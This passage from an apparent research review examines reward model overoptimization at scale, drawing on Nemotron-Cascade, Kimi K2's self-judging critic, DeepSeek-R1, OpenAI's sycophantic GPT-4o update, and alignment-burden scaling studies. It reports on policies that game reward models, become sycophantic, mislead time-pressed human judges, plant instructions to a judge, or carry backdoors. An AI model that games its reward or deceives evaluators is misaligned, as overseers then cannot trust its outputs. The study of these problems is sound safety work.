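*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives clearer evidence that policies exploit the flaws of larger reward models less. It compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same 7-billion-parameter policy, which had already learned to reason. Training with the largest reward model gave the highest style-corrected score on Arena-Hard. Answer lengths stayed much more stable than with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, where the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. The largest reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME25, a set of competition math problems. On code, the choice of reward model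 made less than 1% difference.

Hou and colleagues likewise found that their larger reward model helped mainly on reasoning tasks. Math may benefit most because a reward model has to follow a solution to judge it, and a larger base model does this better. Recognizing preferences about tone or format takes less ability, and the labels may be the limiting factor there.

### Policies that judge themselves

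Kimi K2 was trained without a separate reward model for most open-ended tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes the model as both an actor, which writes several responses to a prompt, and a critic, which compares them in pairs according to written rubrics and ranks them. Some rubrics express general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The model first learned to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

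The critic keeps training during reinforcement learning. The policy also attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and code with unit tests, and Moonshot uses the results to update the critic. Moonshot says it wants the critic to recalibrate its standards as the policy changes. This addresses, without new human labels, the problem Ackermann and colleagues identified, where a reward model fitted to the initial policy's responses becomes outdated.

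However, checkable tasks can correct only some of the critic's errors. If the critic overrates essays that open with a compliment, for example, unit tests and math answers provide no direct evidence of that bias, so the policy could keep exploiting it. The actor and critic also share a pretraining history, so they are likely to share many preferences. Moonshot's account of the method doesn't compare it with a separate, fixed reward model, so it doesn't show how much self-judging helps or harms.

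Other parts of the training limit the effect of a flawed critic. Kimi K2 gets much of its reward from tests and rules instead of its own judgement. The training also includes a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The developers set a maximum response length for each type of task, and they cut off and penalize longer responses. This restricts the length exploit seen with the 7-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* and takes almost no extra compute.

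Judging responses through written comparisons can take more compute than scoring them with a reward model. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses to a prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, but the reward model needed only nine passes to score them. A judge that compares every pair has to run 36 times and read two responses each time, so it reads eight times as much response text, and it must also write its verdicts. Developers can reduce this by comparing only some of the pairs. Self-judging saves the work of building a separate reward model, but not necessarily the compute for running one.

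Moonshot extended the approach in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that grade chat, coding, search and the appearance of finished work, in addition to rewards from automatic checks. To keep the policy from overfitting to one standard, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This resembles an ensemble, but if the same model applies all the rubrics, its biases can affect every score. For some visual puzzles, the feedback comes from Kimi K2, the previous generation's policy.

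Mixture-of-experts models also make the size ratio ambiguous. A conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters would be about a fourteenth the size of Kimi K2 by total parameters but about twice its size by active parameters. Memory use depends mainly on the total count, and computation mainly on the active count. The main experiments on reward model size used conventional models, in which the two counts are the same, so we can't tell from them which count matters for overoptimization.

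When a policy judges its own responses, the judge and the policy have the same number of total and active parameters, so the judge grows whenever the policy does. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor to Kimi K2 with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, both roughly three times Kimi K2's. If a model of that size judges its own responses, the larger judge should reduce overoptimization only if the judge's absolute size matters, rather than its size relative to the policy.

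## Do the measured curves hold for the largest models?

The general pattern probably holds for the largest models, since overoptimization has appeared in several model families, under several training methods and in at least two production systems. The fitted numbers are much less likely to hold. Nobody has published a curve of gold reward against KL distance for a policy or reward model of frontier size, and current training methods change what such a curve would mean.

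### How far the curves would have to stretch

Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas to proxy reward models of up to 3 billion parameters and policies of up to 6 billion. Raychev and colleagues used somewhat larger models, with judges of up to 14 billion parameters and policies of up to 8 billion. Hou and colleagues trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters, but they compared benchmark scores and did not measure a proxy–gold gap.

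Frontier models are far larger than the models in the size sweep. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Its helpfulness reward model has the same architecture, with an added output for the score. If it is also the same size, it has 224 times as many parameters as the largest proxy in the sweep. The sweep covered three tenfold increases in size, and reaching a reward model that large would take another 2.3, or 1.1 if only active parameters are counted.

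### Extrapolating along a curve and across sizes

Gao and colleagues tested one kind of extrapolation by predicting best-of-n results up to n = 60,000 before measuring them. But the predictions reached only 30% farther in d than the data they had based the formula on, and each curve was for a reward model they had already studied.

Predicting the curve of a larger reward model means extrapolating the coefficients α and β across sizes. Gao and colleagues used their trends to predict peak gold scores for different reward model sizes, but those sizes came from the same sweep as the trends. Testing the extrapolation would require fitting the trend to the smaller reward models and checking it on one ten or a hundred times larger. The trend has already failed at the small end of the range, for the two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters.

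Even a roughly correct trend would give poor forecasts for reinforcement learning, because β appears in an exponent. In this example, which again uses invented values, α is 1 and β falls from 0.30 for the smallest proxy to 0.21 for the largest, or 0.03 per tenfold increase in size. The table extends the trend to a reward model of DeepSeek's size.

| Reward model | Assumption | β | KL at peak (nats) |
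|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | End of the sweep | 0.210 | 1,850 |
| 671B | Same trend, total parameters | 0.140 | 228,000 |
| 671B | Trend half as steep | 0.175 | 12,600 |
| 37B | Same trend, active parameters | 0.177 | 10,700 |

Halving the slope, or counting active parameters instead of total ones, moves the predicted peak by a factor of about 20. In a 500-token answer, even 10,700 nats would be more than 20 nats per token, which no useful policy is likely to reach. With these values, all three extrapolations imply that gold reward would never peak in practice. DeepSeek's experience gives some reason to doubt this forecast.

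### Reasons to expect the same pattern

The case that the curves hold for the largest models is stronger for their shape than for their coefficients. β changed smoothly over a thousandfold range of reward model sizes. Other researchers later saw a similar rise and fall with Pythia models, direct alignment methods and generative reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also cites a theoretical result that gold reward must rise and then fall for a broad class of methods that, like best-of-n, don't train the policy.

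Gold reward does not have to decline eventually, although the survey calls the decline a structural guarantee. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found no decline within the range it tested, and optimizing a proxy that differs from the gold reward only by well-behaved noise never makes the gold reward fall. Whether gold reward declines in a particular run depends on the reward model's errors and on how far the policy is optimized.

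*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that its law for the amount of preference data holds across different proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimization methods. Its gold model was more than ten times the size of the one in the original study, but its proxies had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result supports the law under varied conditions only at small scale.

The accuracy of reward models also improves predictably with scale. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits power laws to the validation loss of the POLAR family of reward models, and the fit against training compute explains 99% of the variation. Such a law would help predict how well a very large reward model withstands optimization only if validation loss predicted robustness, and the evidence that it does is weak.

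### Policies that can manipulate the reward model

Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws may break down once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy. They did not expect their experiments to capture this effect, called adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to produce it.

A curve fitted to policies that can't manipulate a reward model gives no information about when larger policies will start to do so. The change can be abrupt, as in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, where networks above a certain size switched to stopping the cars that were trying to merge.

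A policy could manipulate a judge directly by including instructions to the judge in its answer. Wang and colleagues discuss this and subtler methods, such as formatting an answer to trigger a judge's approval, and expect them where policies are more capable than their evaluators. Sycophancy is a milder form of manipulation. Their survey cites a study of twelve models in which larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at inferring what the user believed.

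If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, a policy has to work out the user's opinion to earn the full reward. Exploiting this flaw takes some skill, so policy size could matter here even if it doesn't matter when the reward model gives higher scores to long answers. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared may both have been too weak to show the effect.

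The early peak of the 8-billion-parameter policy in the creative-writing experiments would fit this explanation. But Raychev and colleagues caution that their runs neither identify a mechanism nor show that a larger policy is harmful in itself.

### What long reasoning does to KL distance

The size sweep used ordinary answers to instructions, while DeepSeek allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, most of which can be reasoning before the final answer. The KL distance of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens and 300 nats over 30,000, so the KL distance of a peak measured on short answers can't be used as a KL budget for long ones.

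Dividing by length wouldn't fully solve the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Much of the KL distance can therefore come from text that this reward model does not score. A policy could change its reasoning substantially while its summaries stayed close to the reward model's training data, or make a small but harmful change to the summaries alone. The total KL distance would not distinguish these two cases.

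DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps in its first reinforcement learning stage, and kept most of the same settings in the second. Such resets raised gold reward in the experiments on gradient regularization, so a curve measured with a fixed reference may underestimate gold reward in DeepSeek's training.

### Several rewards at once

In the experiments behind the curves, one learned reward model scored every response. DeepSeek combined several sources of reward:

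$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Rules determine the first term, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code against tests. The second term applies to general prompts, and most of it comes from reward models for helpfulness and safety. The third rewards the policy for reasoning in the right language. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirror this recipe.

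The checks can slow overoptimization or hide it. All the prompts train the same network, so a policy that starts to lose mathematical skill while optimizing the helpfulness reward is also penalized for wrong answers. But a rule that checks only the final answer can't detect poor writing or an invented argument. The location of the peak should therefore depend on the mix of prompts and the weight of each reward, which the fitted formulas leave out.

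Some developers also retrain their reward models between rounds, or keep updating them during training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. The fitted curves describe a fixed reward model, and the closest test of repeated retraining used a policy of only 410 million parameters.

### Who could supply the gold reward?

To measure the curve for a frontier model directly, a developer would need a better judge than the reward model being tested. The gold model of Gao and colleagues was twice the size of their largest proxy, and the one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* was about 17 times the size of its largest proxy. For a 671-billion-parameter reward model, the same ratios would require a gold model of 1.3 to 12 trillion parameters, and a developer who had one would probably want to use it as the reward model.

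Programs can judge tasks with checkable answers, but those tasks least need a learned reward model. For other tasks, the obvious alternative is human judges, who have weaknesses that the gold-model design leaves out. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose responses that only appear to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

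Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with language models. They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter policies, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then had up to 3 minutes to judge each answer and up to 10 minutes to judge each program. The 35 judges of answers were experienced readers, and the 10 judges of programs were students who knew Python and could run their own tests.

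For the questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and another from general chat preferences. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
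|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the policy's outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained policy gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

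These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the effect may be explained by major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After correcting the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

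The error rates before training are useful even if the reinforcement learning stage had bugs, because those bugs shouldn't affect them much. Judges were wrong about more than 40% of the initial policy's answers to the reading questions, and random guessing would have made them wrong half the time. So people working under time pressure are a poor gold standard for some tasks, even when nobody has optimized a policy against their judgments.

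A little arithmetic shows how this could hide overoptimization. If a share c of answers is correct, and judges accept correct answers with probability h and wrong ones with probability f, their approval rate is

$$A = c\,h + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct. If f rises from 41% to 65% while c and h stay the same, approval rises by 12 points even though no more answers are correct. A developer who used approval as the gold reward would see the curve still rising. Giving experts more time would help, but it would make each point on the curve more expensive.

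### DeepSeek's limit on its preference reward

The best-documented case at frontier scale is DeepSeek-R1. Its final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. A plot in the supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines.

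DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

The developers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons, fewer than the 90,000 used for each proxy in the size sweep. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base model, labelled each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, which should have weakened the most familiar exploit, writing longer responses to get a higher reward.

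Stopping early seems to have worked. The version published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives scores before and after the final stage:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
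| AIME 2024 (math) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Scores on the preference benchmarks rose substantially, with no drop in contest programming performance. But the final stage also included reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the 400 steps. Language models also judge both preference benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences.

In this case, long optimization was not safe even though the reward model had the same architecture as the policy, and presumably the same size. The case provides little other evidence about size, because DeepSeek did not compare reward models or policies of different sizes, and training steps can't be converted into KL distance. A smaller reward model might have failed much sooner, as one would expect from the size sweep.

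The decline on Codeforces also isn't quite a fall in gold reward. The comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model contained no reasoning questions, so it did not measure skill at contest programming. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or it may have lost an unrelated skill while genuinely becoming more helpful. DeepSeek gives the first explanation, which is plausible, but the published plot is consistent with both. A curve of human-judged helpfulness on general prompts would distinguish them.

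### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o affected far more people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several changes, along with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

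A small calculation shows how a new reward can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point under the main reward but gains 3 under the thumbs reward, and the thumbs reward has weight w. Flattery pays when

$$3w - (1-w) > 0$$

which means when w is above 25%. At 20% the combined reward still discourages flattery, and at 30% it encourages it. Training can then push the policy steadily in the new direction. The size of the reward model doesn't appear in this calculation, and a larger one that predicted users' ratings more accurately might reward flattery just as much.

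The update also shows how hard it is to find a gold standard. The offline results were reassuring, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. The problem became clear within two days of the full release. The A/B test was not an independent check, because user approval had also helped to train the model.

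OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish results for the update without the thumbs reward. The case is evidence that overoptimization occurs in production systems, but it does not show whether size has an effect, because OpenAI did not give the sizes of the policy or the reward models.

### Why fits to small models can mislead

Canale examines the wider question of whether alignment gets harder as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* defines an alignment burden, the effort needed to bring some kind of failure below a fixed target in a model with N parameters, and assumes that it follows a power law:

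$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

This α is unrelated to the coefficient in the gold reward formulas. If the available budget grows in proportion to N, the burden takes up a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1 and a growing share when the exponent is above 1.

Problems arise when the total burden combines several kinds of failure with different exponents. Its local exponent is then an average of theirs, weighted by each kind's share of the burden, and

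$$\frac{d\,\alpha_{\text{local}}}{d\log N} = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) \ge 0$$

where the variance uses the same weights. As the model grows, the fastest-growing kind makes up more of the total, so the local exponent rises. A power law fitted to small models therefore underestimates the burden for large ones.

For example, let the burden be $10N^{0.5} + 0.1N^{1.5}$, with N in billions. Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, it looks like a power law with an exponent of 0.54. Extending that fit to a trillion parameters gives a burden of about 410, but the true value is about 3,480.

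Overoptimization could behave similarly if larger models make simple exploits rarer but manipulation more common. Small-scale experiments would then mostly measure the simple exploits. This is only a possibility, because nobody has separated simple exploits from manipulation at several model sizes. The result also does not hold if some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger models.

### A preregistered test up to 72 billion parameters

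Canale also measured several exponents in two studies, after registering the protocol, analysis code and decision rules. One study reanalysed public data on small Pythia classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. The other fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with small adapters and counted the training examples needed to correct four kinds of behaviour. The table gives exponents for the computation required, with intervals wide enough to hold for all the analyses in a study at once.

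| Failure corrected | Model sizes | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to attack (spam task) | 7.6M–2.6B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| False answers | 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.5B–72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.5B–72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 0.5B–14B | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |

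The burden clearly grew more slowly than model size for the first three, but the results for the last two are inconclusive. When the trainer did not know the backdoor's trigger, training on 4,096 safety examples did not remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes.

None of these exponents describes reward model overoptimization, which Canale lists as a risk but did not measure. Canale suggests measuring it by the KL budget or reward model size that keeps gold reward within a target, and warns that policy size and reward model size often vary together.

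The results bear on extrapolation because the exponent for false answers depended on the range of model sizes. In an exploratory analysis, it was −0.05 over all sizes, 0.18 from 3 billion parameters up and 0.63 from 7 billion up. A forecast based on the whole range would have missed most of that change. Agreement with the user's stated view also rose from 61% in the smallest untrained model to 96% in the largest. If a reward model favors agreement, a larger policy may therefore start closer to exploiting that preference.

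The sycophancy runs show that a single run at the largest size can mislead. The registered experiment had only one run at 72 billion parameters, and it needed far more examples than the runs at smaller sizes. The fitted exponent from 7 billion parameters up was 1.22, which suggested a growing burden. Canale then added two runs at 72 billion. Both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the exponent fell to 0.93. Large-scale comparisons of overoptimization also often have only one run per size, including the creative-writing runs that provide the best evidence for an effect of policy size.
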